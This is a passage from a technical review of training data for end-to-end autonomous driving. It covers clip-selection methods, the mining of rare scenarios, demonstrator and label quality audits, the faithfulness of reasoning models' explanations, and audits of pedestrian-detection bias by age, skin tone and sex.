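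MOSAIC's advantage over other careful selection methods is smaller. A diversity method, which chooses clips that differ as much as possible from one another, reached 83.6 points with 4,000 clips, less than one point below MOSAIC. Counting its trial runs, MOSAIC used 57% less computation than random selection and 16% less than the diversity method to reach the same score at the largest budget, but it wasn't the best choice at small budgets.

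The method assumes that each group contributes independently. In one check, the sum of the separate curves overestimated the actual score by up to 1.5 points, partly because groups overlap and partly because the curves extrapolate from small trials.

### What MOSAIC can miss

Rare events have as little effect on an average score as they do on the average training loss. If the example included a third group, C, of roadworks at night, and these scenes made up 0.1% of the test set, they could raise the overall score by at most 0.1 points. If *a* is 0.1 and *τ* is 50, 50 clips from C would achieve almost two thirds of that improvement, but the first clip would add only 0.002 points. The method would select that clip only after about 460 clips from A and 1,100 from B, so with a budget of 1,000 clips it would select none from C.

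The trial runs would probably not detect the benefit either. When Dimlioglu and colleagues repeated a MOSAIC run with 250 clips, changing only the random starting conditions, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. An effect of 0.1 points would be too small to distinguish from this variation, so the fitted curve for C would mostly reflect chance.

Grouping by city creates a separate difficulty because each city has both routine traffic and emergencies, so its curve describes an average clip from that city. In the experiment, Boston and Singapore gave the largest early gains, Pittsburgh improved the score more steadily, and Las Vegas added least. A developer can use these results to decide where to collect more data of the usual kind, but not to find out whether Las Vegas has an unusual junction that the model can't handle.

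The groups based on written descriptions are closer to scenarios but still broad. One has words such as "crosswalks" and "pedestrians", and another has "overcast" and "cloudy". The researchers instructed the language model that wrote the descriptions to leave out objects and events it was unsure about. This reduces invented details, but the description could then omit an unfamiliar object that made the clip valuable.

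The order within each group matters most for rare cases, but the paper gives two conflicting orders. According to its description of the method, MOSAIC ranks clips by the current model's score and takes the high-scoring ones first, which are the clips the model already handles well. In a later experiment that removes the grouping step, the researchers take the lowest-scoring clips first and describe this as the ranking part of MOSAIC. This second order would start with the model's failures, which the first would leave until last.

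It seems more likely that they ran the second, because it matches their explanation of the results. They attribute most of the improvement up to 800 clips to ranking and report that adding low-scoring clips helps less after that. A developer who wants to copy the method would have to check the code or test both orders.

Starting with failures can put some of the worst-labelled clips first. The score depends on annotations of the road and of other vehicles, so a wrong annotation can make a clip score badly.

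MOSAIC's mathematics allows separate averages for different groups of test scenes, so a developer could group clips by hazard and give each hazard its own heavily weighted measure. But Dimlioglu and colleagues report results for rules such as lane keeping, averaged over the whole test set, so the savings of up to 82% apply to general driving quality.

### Finding rare clips in fleet recordings

Targeted training requires a way to find the right clips. Xu and colleagues built the WOD-E2E benchmark from Waymo's driving logs, using rules to find scenarios such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or a uniformed person directing traffic. These rules use automatically generated labels for objects, maps and predicted movements. They also used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to search for particular objects.

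In one set of logs covering 6.39 million miles, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of this material, which gives the benchmark's figure of 0.03%.

The 0.03% figure includes only clips that the search found and the reviewers accepted. It doesn't estimate how often rare scenarios occur, because the case study doesn't report how many suitable clips the search missed. A search rule that depends on automatic labels will miss any object those labels leave out. The figure also covers all categories combined, so a particular event, such as a cyclist falling over, is much rarer.

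Models are evaluated on these clips against three possible paths per scene, which human raters score from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the same score as a rated path if it stays within a set limit of that path. Beyond the limit, the score falls rapidly with distance, to a minimum of 4. At higher speeds, the limit after five seconds is 1.8 metres to the side and 7.2 metres along the road. This scoring method avoids penalising sensible alternatives, but the test is still open-loop.

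On this scale, fine-tuning an already trained model (training it further) on the small set of WOD-E2E training clips raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving the model images from several cameras added another 0.08 points, and generating several paths instead of one added 0.09. The small effect of fine-tuning isn't surprising, since the training set has only 2,037 clips spread over 11 categories. The result suggests that a small, mixed set of rare clips is less useful than the concentrated additions in the Li Auto experiment, but the two studies use different measures.

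The benchmark's public ranking gives mixed evidence on whether unrelated driving data helps. Xu and colleagues conclude that such data helps models based on large language models, but one such model trained only on WOD-E2E scored 7.74, while another that added two other datasets scored 7.56. The best model, at 7.99, also used additional data, but its developers had trained it to maximise the benchmark's score. These entries differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the data.

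Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, used Gemini, a language model, for most of their search for long-tail scenarios. They gave it 30-second clips from the front cameras of cars operated by Motional, a self-driving company, and asked it to rate each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed every clip rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.7% of them as long-tail. The finished dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each.

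The confirmation rate measures how often the model was right when it selected a clip. It doesn't cover the clips scored below 5, which the experts didn't review. Using only the front camera also makes it easy to miss a hazard that approaches from the side or behind.

Both the model and the experts searched for situations in which something unusual changed how the car drove, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This criterion excludes harmless oddities, such as a strange vehicle parked far from the road. But it can also exclude cases where the driver should have reacted and didn't, which may be the cases a developer needs to find.

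Mobileye's Meteor searches for rare failures rather than rare scenes, so it can leave out unusual situations that the model already handles. But such a tool needs a reliable standard of correct driving to recognise failures, and it will miss any mistake that the standard doesn't cover.

### Showing the model critical moments more often

A developer can change the effective mix of training data without collecting more, by drawing some clips more often during training. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, tested this with offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded driving which actions lead to high rewards, without trying actions on the road. The rewards favoured progress along the route and penalised coming too close to other vehicles, leaving the path, jerky driving and running red lights.

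The models learned from more than 100,000 recorded scenarios and then drove in simulation. Six of them used the same recordings but drew them with different weights. Guillen-Perez compared three ways of deciding which material was critical:

- **Danger rules** gave more weight to sudden braking or steering, vehicles on a collision course and closeness to the edge of the road.
- **Disagreement** used five simpler models, each trained on a different 80% of the data. Situations in which they proposed different actions received more weight.
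- **Rare actions** gave more weight to moments when the human driver did something statistically unusual, such as braking hard.

Each method could weight either single moments or whole scenarios. With uniform sampling, the model collided in 16.0% of test scenarios, or 14.0% when its training also included an imitation term. The weighted models had lower collision rates throughout:

| Basis for the weights | Single moments | Whole scenarios |
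|---|---|---|
| Danger rules | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Rare actions | 6.5% | 9.0% |

The paper emphasises the fall from 16.0% to 5.5%, but 14.0% is probably the fairer starting point, because the paper describes an imitation term in the training of all the weighted models. Weighting single moments reduced collisions more than weighting whole scenarios did, but a model with scenario weights made the best progress along the route.

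It is unclear how many scenarios each model drove. The paper reports 1,000, but all 32 percentages in its main results are multiples of 0.5, which would be expected with 200 scenarios and is very unlikely with 1,000, unless the figures were rounded. With 200 scenarios, rates of 14.0% and 5.5% would mean 28 and 11 collisions, a difference that is still unlikely to be chance, but rates of 6.5% and 5.5% would differ by only two collisions.

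Even so, this experiment is stronger evidence about driving than the Li Auto test of targeted clips, because it tested the models in closed loop. It also separates the effect of the data mix from that of the amount, since every model had access to the same recordings. The models received the exact positions of vehicles and lanes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same weights would help a network that has to recognise a hazard from camera images.

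The success of selecting data by disagreement seems to conflict with a result from the MOSAIC experiments. When Dimlioglu and colleagues selected the clips on which the planner was least certain, it scored 73.5 points with 4,000 clips, compared with 80.4 for random selection.

A likely reason is that the two methods measure different kinds of uncertainty. A single planner can be uncertain because several paths are equally good, and more clips of that situation won't remove that uncertainty. Five models trained on different data are more likely to disagree when examples are scarce. Guillen-Perez also kept the ordinary recordings in the training data, while the MOSAIC comparison added only the uncertain clips to a small starting set of 1,000.

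### Effects on ordinary driving

Giving rare scenarios more weight in training leaves less for everything else. Fine-tuning adds the risk of forgetting, because adjusting a network to new clips can overwrite what it learned earlier. Detecting forgetting requires testing the network on ordinary driving before and after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues report a gain from 7.14 to 7.22, but their test contained only long-tail scenes, so it can't show whether ordinary driving got worse.

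Huang and colleagues offer indirect evidence on how well training transfers between rare and more general driving. They trained the same type of model either on their long-tail clips or on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark with a broader selection of traffic. On the long-tail test, the model trained on NAVSIM scored 52.6, while one trained on long-tail clips scored 65.0. On the NAVSIM test, the model trained on NAVSIM scored 82.0, while one trained on long-tail clips scored 72.7, despite extra training on written explanations that had raised its score on the long-tail test to 73.1.

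These results don't measure forgetting, because the long-tail model had never trained on NAVSIM. The datasets also use different sensors, and both tests are largely open-loop. Still, the results don't support the idea that a model trained on difficult scenes will automatically handle the rest.

Training heavily on one kind of rare scene may also be less harmful than it appears. Work zones make up a large share of the long-tail dataset. When Huang and colleagues limited them to 20% of the training clips, the score on the unchanged test fell from 73.1 to 68.1. The limit also made the dataset smaller, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the score fell because the work zones were less varied or because there was too little data.

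Mixing rare clips with ordinary ones is the simplest protection against forgetting. If a scenario makes up 0.01% of the data and a developer raises its share of the training samples to 10%, the model trains on that scenario 1,000 times as often and on everything else only about 10% less often. Ordinary driving may therefore get only slightly worse, as long as training still includes the full range of ordinary clips.

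The same weighting also increases the share of bad examples in training. In the earlier example, an attacker supplied 100 of the 500 clips, and these false clips made up 0.0025% of the dataset. If the developer draws 10% of the training samples from that scenario, the false clips make up 2% of the training samples. The share of clips with honest mistakes grows by the same factor, so the more a developer relies on a small set of rare clips, the more accurate those clips need to be.

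## Experiments and audits on the quality of demonstrations and labels

A recording can be accurate in every detail and still be hard to learn from. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) reports an example from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The demonstrator, PDM-Lite, was a rule-based program that read the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian from the simulator, while TransFuser++, the model trained on its demonstrations, had only a camera and lidar.

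By default, PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian who is about to enter its path, even one still hidden by a parked vehicle. The researchers adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about four metres from the pedestrian, who was by then easier to see. Models trained on the adjusted driving hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although PDM-Lite's own rate of pedestrian collisions didn't change. The paper gives only this approximate ratio, not the number of collisions.

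The researchers attribute this to the clear signal that the adjusted style gives the model. With the default style, the car may brake when the image shows little more than a parked van, so the model has to infer from the image that someone might appear. With the adjusted style, the car brakes when a pedestrian is directly in front of it.

Cautious driving can still be good training data. A demonstrator that slowed down beside every parked van would also be easy to imitate, because the van is visible. A demonstrator is hard to imitate when it reacts to things that the model can't sense.

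A demonstrator with too much information also keeps emergencies out of the data. In one night-time failure, a pedestrian was barely visible until the headlights lit them a few frames before the collision, and the trained model failed to recognise the danger in time. PDM-Lite would have braked earlier, so its recordings probably contained no examples of a car still moving at speed with a pedestrian just ahead. The researchers think the model never learned to brake in that situation.

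### Limiting the demonstrator to what the model can sense

Training a model on a program with inside information is known as "learning by cheating". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the approach as influential because the finished model still needs only its own sensors. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tested how much the inside information costs. They modified PDM-Lite in two ways:

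- **Visibility.** The program ignores road users and traffic lights outside the model's camera view, and takes weather and time of day into account when deciding what is visible.
- **Uncertainty.** It brakes for visible hazards nearby instead of relying on exact speeds, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves larger margins when turning across oncoming traffic.

They then trained the same TransFuser++ model on the same amount of driving from each version. They measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The average score of three trained models rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on 220 routes of about 150 metres. The demonstrator's own driving score was almost the same before and after.

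The gain is probably larger on the long routes because infractions accumulate along them. The experiment supports the earlier result on pedestrians, but it changed visibility and safety margins together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for human demonstrations. Like a camera, a person can't see through a parked van, so human reactions should be easier to explain from camera images than PDM-Lite's. But people also react to things a camera clip doesn't contain, such as a siren or their memory of a hidden driveway from earlier trips. Missing information also caused one of TransFuser++'s failures. It had no rear camera, so it couldn't tell that a vehicle approaching from behind was an ambulance, and it did not give way.

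*DriveZero* (2026) replaces the human paths in real recordings with paths from a program that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, then trains a camera-only model on them. The program works from a structured description of the scene, so it may react to things that are hard to see in the images.

### Rare labels and critical moments

TransFuser++ selects one of eight target speed classes, from standing still to 20 metres per second. The original training method gave rare classes more weight, a common way to handle unbalanced data. As a result, an error in a frame labelled "stop" counted about one sixteenth as much as an error in a frame labelled 16 metres per second.

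When Zimmerlin and colleagues removed these weights, the driving score on 400 short routes rose from 82 to 85, averaged over three training runs. "Stop" was the most common label and had a low weight. Many "stop" frames showed the car waiting at a red light, where one more example adds little, but others showed it braking for a pedestrian or a stop sign and were among the most important in the dataset. Because the low weight applied to both, training penalized the model only slightly for ignoring brief braking.

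Guillen-Perez, by contrast, found that giving more weight to rare actions reduced collisions, but those actions, such as hard braking, were critical as well as unusual. The speed classes grouped critical moments with routine ones, so a label's frequency was a poor guide to its importance.

The researchers then tried discarding frames instead of weighting them. They kept every frame in which the demonstrator's target speed changed by more than 0.1 metres per second from the previous frame, or the direction to any point on its path changed by more than half a degree. They also kept a random 14% of the remaining frames, for a total of 51% of the dataset. They doubled the number of passes through the data to keep the amount of training similar.

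On CARLA's secret test routes, the driving score was 5.6 with filtering and 5.2 without. This is evidence that half the frames were redundant, but not that removing them improves driving, because the models completed only about 12% of each route on average and the paper gives one score for each version. The random 14% may also matter, because a model trained only on changes would have few examples of when to do nothing.

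### Shortcuts from the car's own motion

Copying past actions fails in the frames where the action changes. Besides the copycat problem, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the inertia problem, in which a model that receives its own speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

The same paper argues that more data can't remove such shortcuts. If an input already contains part of the answer, copying that input solves that part of the training task exactly, however many examples there are. In driving, the copied value is only approximately right, because drivers do eventually brake. Examples where the driver's action changes therefore still provide a training signal, but they have little effect on the average loss when most of the data is steady driving.

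Developers have tried to strengthen that signal by giving more weight to frames in which the action changes, or to remove the shortcut by randomly hiding past motion during training. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drones, traces both methods to earlier work. It also shows a limit of the second method. When the drone's model did not receive the last speed command, it relied on the measured speed instead.

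Open-loop tests often fail to reveal the problem. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) cites evidence that models given the car's past motion do very well in open-loop tests and worse in closed-loop ones. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes how planners without cameras scored competitively on an established benchmark by using the car's own state. NAVSIM addresses this weakness by removing scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed, and by scoring safety and progress in a short simulation instead of distance to the recorded path.

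On WOD-E2E, the benchmark that Waymo built from rare situations, Nguyen and colleagues report a score of 7.31 for a small network that received only the car's own state as input, 7.51 for a camera-based model and 8.10 for human driving. On NAVSIM, the corresponding scores were 65.6, 85.4 and 94.5. A respectable open-loop score on rare scenes is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised the hazard.

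The difference is much clearer when the model drives. In the comparison by Zimmerlin and colleagues, TransFuser++ completed 67% of 220 short CARLA routes without an infraction, while AD-MLP, a planner without cameras, completed none. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) presents a more specific closed-loop test, based on Waymo recordings, that keeps the scene the same but changes the destination, so a planner that only extends its past motion will go the wrong way.

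The navigation shortcut is also hard to remove. After improving the demonstrator, Nguyen and colleagues found that, even in clear weather and light traffic, their model still ignored other vehicles and obstacles and steered sharply towards the next route point when that point lay in a neighbouring lane. They changed the network to process the route point together with the scene, and gave it three points instead of one. The driving score on the long routes rose from 34.1 to 42.1, but the cars strayed from the route more often, because the shortcut had also helped them return to it after mistakes.

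Models can also learn to react to irrelevant objects that happened to be present when drivers braked. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in SparseDrive, a published planner, by removing one detected object at a time from the planner's internal representation and measuring how far the planned path moved. They then compared that movement with the scene's geometry, which shows whether the object is in the car's way or about to be.

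On average, relevant road users influenced the planner's path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But in individual frames, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one did. Making the planner ignore such objects changed its open-loop results by less than 0.1 metres, so a test based on distance would barely show the difference.

The geometric rule is questionable in rare scenarios. It would treat a child standing still beside the road as irrelevant, although a good driver would slow down. Some reactions that the method classifies as errors may therefore be sensible caution.

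### Label errors that distort test scores

Wrong labels in the training set can change how a car drives. Many audits measure only how wrong labels in the test set change a model's score, because measuring the effect on driving requires correcting the training set and retraining the model.

*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) examined the boxes that mark vehicles in lidar data. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. The dataset gives each scan a single timestamp, but annotators appear to have fitted each box to the laser points without allowing for when the laser hit that vehicle.

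One audit took ten sequences from each of three datasets and used the timing of the laser points and physically plausible motion to calculate where the labelled boxes should have been. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. Errors along the direction of travel had a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres in Argoverse 2, a widely used public dataset, and about 0.85 metres in MAN TruckScenes, which was recorded from trucks.

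Errors were largest for fast vehicles, and were as large for nearby vehicles as for distant ones. The study gives no results for rare types of vehicle. It used only the fastest sequences from Argoverse 2 and excluded objects slower than 3 metres per second, so its figures overstate the average error.

To estimate the effect on benchmarks, the researchers added random errors of this size to the Argoverse 2 test labels and re-evaluated an existing detector, VoxelNeXt. Its average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. A combined score fell by 4.3 points, far more than the 0.3 points by which VoxelNeXt had beaten the previous best detector. Errors in the test labels could therefore change which model appears better.

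Random label errors may not show how real ones affect driving, because real errors tend to lean in one direction within a dataset. The boxes tended to be too far ahead in Argoverse 2 and too far behind in MAN TruckScenes. A model trained on such labels could learn the same offset, and would then score better on a test set that shared it. The study did not retrain a model to test this.

Missing boxes are a larger problem in camera datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked several people to search each image for objects, and at least eleven to judge the class of every object found. They covered all 7,481 labelled images in KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012, and 3,475 images of city streets in Cityscapes. The rates below are relative to the number of original labels:

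| Dataset | Objects counted | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | All | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI | Large and unambiguous | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | All | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | Large and unambiguous | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

KITTI's 57.4% includes objects in areas that the dataset's creators marked as "don't care" and deliberately left unlabelled, so it is not an ordinary error rate. The unlabelled objects are mostly small, partly hidden or tightly packed, which could include a pedestrian emerging between parked cars. The overall rates don't show whether rare classes such as trams are missed more often than cars.

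Penquitt and colleagues then tested existing detectors against both sets of labels. The average precision of RT-DETR, which had been trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 on those labels to 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects described in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The researchers conclude that detector rankings are largely stable across datasets, but on KITTI's new labels Grounding DINO scored higher than every detector trained on that dataset.

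On the new labels, RT-DETR's average detection rate was 37%, compared with 62% for Grounding DINO, which suggests that KITTI's labels had also affected detector behaviour. The researchers suspect that detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to its labels, which would include learning to ignore the kinds of object they leave out. RT-DETR and Grounding DINO also differ in design and earlier training, so a direct test would train the same detector once on the original labels and once on the corrected ones.

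### Label errors that change the model

Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, retrained their model for each kind of localization error. The model draws a map of lane markings, road edges and pedestrian crossings from the car's sensor data. Developers could train such a model cheaply by using existing maps as labels for recordings from customers' cars. But if a car's position estimate is wrong, the map label is shifted or rotated relative to the camera image.

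The researchers simulated such errors in the Argoverse 2 training data and left the test data unchanged, so any fall in the score reflects a change in the model. The score is the mean average precision over five types of map element:

| Simulated error in the car's position | Labels affected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.8 |
| Drift of up to 2 m and 1°, then a jump back | 50% | 43.1 |
| The same drift | 100% | 38.9 |
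| Smooth wandering of up to 1 m | 100% | 37.8 |
| Smooth wandering of up to 2 m | 100% | 27.0 |

Corrupting half the labels lowered performance by 2.7 points and corrupting all of them lowered it by 6.9, so correct labels partly compensated for bad ones. Each setting was trained only once, and between two other settings, the one with larger errors did about a point better, so small differences in the results mean little.

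Errors in the car's heading were especially damaging. A heading error of 1 degree moves a lane marking 30 metres away by about half a metre but hardly moves one beside the car. The wandering paths were so harmful partly because the researchers turned the car's recorded heading to match its false direction of travel, which rotated the whole map label.

Scores did not fall more for less common map elements. Under the most harmful error, the score for dashed lane markings fell by 53%, from 36.7 to 17.2, while the score for pedestrian crossings, which are probably rarer, fell by 23%, from 40.0 to 30.8. The experiment measured map quality, not driving, and the errors it tested affected all places alike. Labels from a real fleet would be worse in tunnels and on streets between tall buildings, where satellite positioning is less reliable than on open roads. If a rare scenario occurs mainly in such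 places, it could have too few correct labels to compensate for the wrong ones.

### Cleaning labels automatically

Checking every label by hand is too expensive for large datasets. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) tested a cheaper method at Mercedes-Benz. An ordinary detector first marks the places where its prediction differs from the label. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then checks the label against a cropped image.

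The researchers corrupted about 30% of the labels in a test portion of KITTI by moving boxes, changing classes, and removing or adding boxes. Their best version used a Llama model fine-tuned on similar errors and trained to explain its decisions. It detected 92% of the errors, and 94% of the labels it rejected were wrong. Without fine-tuning, the same model detected 14% of the misplaced boxes that reached it. GPT-4.1, also without fine-tuning, detected 59% of these but 95% of the wrong classes.

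In a test on nuImages, a dataset with more than 800,000 boxes and 23 classes, about 15% of the labels were deliberately corrupted, including those used to train the detector. The system found 77% of the errors, and 78% of the labels it rejected were wrong.

The system did worse on genuine errors. It flagged 71 of KITTI's original test labels, of which 39 (55%) were wrong. Many of the wrong labels marked objects that were completely hidden from the camera. A developer who deleted every flagged label would have removed 32 correct ones. The 55% is lower than the 94% above mainly because genuine errors are much rarer than the artificial ones, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the system flags.

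The false alarms matter most for rare scenarios. In a cleaning test on the damaged data, the system removed 696 of 758 artificial errors, along with 46 valid labels. Vasa and colleagues note that these valid labels often belong to the long tail, because even advanced models flag difficult or ambiguous objects as errors. This matches the theoretical result that automatic filters have difficulty separating mislabelled examples from unusual ones. The researchers recommend that people review the flagged labels, but they don't compare removal rates for rare and common classes.

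The method also has trouble with consistent errors. If every tram in a dataset is labeled "bus", the detector learns to classify trams as buses, and its predictions match the wrong labels. An attacker who changes labels consistently could exploit the same weakness.

Like the other audits, this one measured the benefit of cleaning labels in test scores. Damaging the test labels lowered a detector's average precision from 0.38 to 0.22, and cleaning them raised it to 0.33. The detector stayed the same throughout, so these figures don't show that cleaning makes a model better.

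Penquitt and colleagues ran a broader test on genuine label errors, although it didn't include AutoVDC. On KITTI, the best method listed the objects that a detector was most confident about but that the labels omitted or contradicted. At the method's best setting, this list contained 62% of the label errors, and 57% of its entries were errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. Three methods designed to find label errors did worse, although earlier studies had found that such methods work well on artificial errors.

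### Why annotators miss rare cases

These audits count errors but give little evidence of how they arise. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research organisations in Europe. They identified 18 recurring problems, including objects labelled with the wrong class, poorly synchronised sensors, and suppliers who never learn what the labels are for.

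Several of these problems especially affect rare cases. Annotators work from written guidelines, and one interviewee pointed out that these can't cover situations nobody has foreseen. Another described uncertainty about whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. A third had used a list of object types from the United States that didn't include trams, so even a careful annotator would have had no correct label for them.

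Longer guidelines don't necessarily improve labels. One specialist argued that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand their task. Interviewees also described a lack of feedback between annotators and the people who use the labels, so the same mistakes recur. Automatic labelling can make this worse when annotators approve its suggestions without checking them.

The study is useful for finding causes, but it doesn't measure error rates or the effect on a trained model. The researchers also dropped problems that came up three times or fewer, so their list may leave out unusual causes.

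### Written reasoning as a label

Vision-language-action models add another kind of label, because developers train them on written explanations as well as recorded paths. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained model's explanations agree with its paths. The paper's dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios from Germany, including roadworks, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

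The researchers tested ten models on the 400 scenarios reserved for evaluation. In each scenario, they compared the model's planned path with four written actions, which were steering and acceleration over the first three seconds and over the next two. All four actions matched the path in 3% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths, but all four actions matched in only 14% of its scenarios. That standard is strict, and 56% of Alpamayo 2's actions matched when counted individually.

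The researchers next used a simple vehicle model to carry out the written actions. This improved the planning score for eight of the ten models, which suggests that their explanations were often better than their paths. For Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the original paths scored better. The comparison somewhat favors the written actions because the researchers had tuned the vehicle model on recorded driving from the same dataset. The test was also open-loop.

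Removing the reasoning had little effect on the paths. On a scale from 0 to 10, Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06 with its reasoning and 5.10 when the part of the network that produces the path couldn't access it. Of the three other models tested this way, two improved slightly and one got slightly worse. Even when the researchers made the Alpamayo models produce nonsensical explanations, the paths stayed mostly sensible.

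*Alpamayo-R1* raises the concern that wrong causes in automatically written explanations could teach a model the wrong reasons for braking. If the model's path barely depends on its explanation, a wrong explanation may do little harm during driving, but a correct one is also poor evidence that the path is safe.

Explanations can still affect the model during training. Huang and colleagues' model did better on long-tail scenes when its training data included written explanations. Wagner and colleagues tested the models as released, without retraining them on better or worse explanations, so their experiment can't show how errors in explanations change what a model learns. Almost all of their scenarios are unusual, so the experiment also leaves open whether explanations and paths disagree more often in rare situations than in ordinary driving.

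## Audits of which people, places and conditions are missing

A dataset can have accurate labels and skilful drivers and still contain hardly any children, wheelchair users or rainy nights. Researchers call this bias, but they also use the word when a model does worse on one group than on another, or when one group suffers more harm, for instance because cars hit its members more often.

Auditors usually measure a pedestrian detector's performance by its miss rate, the share of labelled people it doesn't find, and compare the rates for two groups. The harm to each group also depends on how often cars encounter its members, how often a miss leads to a collision and how severe the injuries are.

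A detector can do well on a group that is rare in the training data and badly on a common one, so counting who is in the data can't replace testing the model.

### Children

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four test sets. Two annotators labelled pedestrians as adults or children and as male or female. The study included only people at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden from view. The researchers later revised the study and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

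In the revised version, the eight detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average, and all of them did worse on children. How unfair a detector looks depends on whether its two miss rates are compared by difference or by ratio. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, missed about 26% of children and 5% of adults, while PRNet, designed for pedestrians, missed 61% and 44%. The gaps are similar in percentage points (21 and 17), but Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults and PRNet only 1.4 times as often. Faster R-CNN therefore looks less fair by ratio, even though it missed a much smaller share of children than PRNet did.

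Children are rare in the data, making up 591 of the 20,115 people labelled by age (2.9%). Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people in six common driving datasets and also found children "extremely underrepresented".

That doesn't prove that scarcity causes the misses. Li and colleagues checked the effect of imbalance by discarding up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the gap remained. This shows that the gap isn't an artefact of having so many adults in the test. But they didn't retrain the detectors, so the check doesn't measure the effect of imbalance in the training data.

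The researchers attribute the gap between children and adults to size, because children took up less of the image than adults and missed pedestrians took up less than detected ones. A child 1.15 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres is as tall in the image as a 1.73-metre adult at 30 metres. Size probably explains part of the gap, but the study doesn't compare children and adults of equal height in the image, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain.

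The gap doesn't translate directly into injuries either, because a car processes many images per second. If misses in five successive images were independent, the detectors would miss a child in all five 1.6% of the time and an adult 0.08% of the time, a ratio of more than 20. If the same people went undetected in every image, the ratio would stay at 1.8. The real ratio is probably somewhere in between, since a person who is small or partly hidden in one image is usually still small or partly hidden in the next.

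### Skin tone and sex

The first version of the study reported that detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of lighter-skinned ones. King's College London publicised this result in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, which added that the difference grew in low light and low contrast.

Two detectors accounted for almost the whole gap. YOLOX missed 8.1% of lighter-skinned and 38.8% of darker-skinned pedestrians, and RetinaNet missed 10.8% and 38.8%. The average difference for the other six was 0.2 percentage points. YOLOX and RetinaNet had identical miss rates for darker-skinned pedestrians, equivalent to 306 of 789, which is unusual and may indicate a processing error.

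The revised version no longer shows a gap by skin tone. On average, the detectors missed 29.7% of darker-skinned and 30.2% of lighter-skinned pedestrians. In the images with the lowest contrast, the averages were 44.0% and 44.8%. YOLOX missed fewer than 5% of darker-skinned pedestrians at every level of contrast. The study's current figures support the claim about children but not the publicised claim about skin tone.

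This doesn't rule out smaller differences or differences in other detectors. All the skin-tone labels come from one American dataset, BDD100K, and from an earlier project, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), which tested whether standard detection methods work equally well for different skin tones. With 789 darker-skinned people, the difference for a single detector is uncertain by three or four points. The data had about 3.5 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one, yet there was no average gap in performance between the two groups.

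Women made up 45% of the people labelled by sex, and the first version of the study found no significant overall difference between women and men. But at night, all eight detectors missed women more often. For the four designed for pedestrians, the difference ranged from 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. A shortage of women in the data is an unlikely explanation, but the study doesn't establish why darkness would make women harder to detect than men.

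Audits of this kind also leave out the people who are hardest to detect. Annotators can't reliably judge age or skin tone from a few pixels, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues left out anyone who appeared below a minimum size in the image. Their results therefore apply mainly to people fairly close to the car.

### Posture and hidden legs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit, examined whether detection depends on a pedestrian's posture and on what hides them. It tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors included versions of YOLOv12, which is newer than any model Li and colleagues tested. The audit derived each person's posture from 17 marked points on the body.

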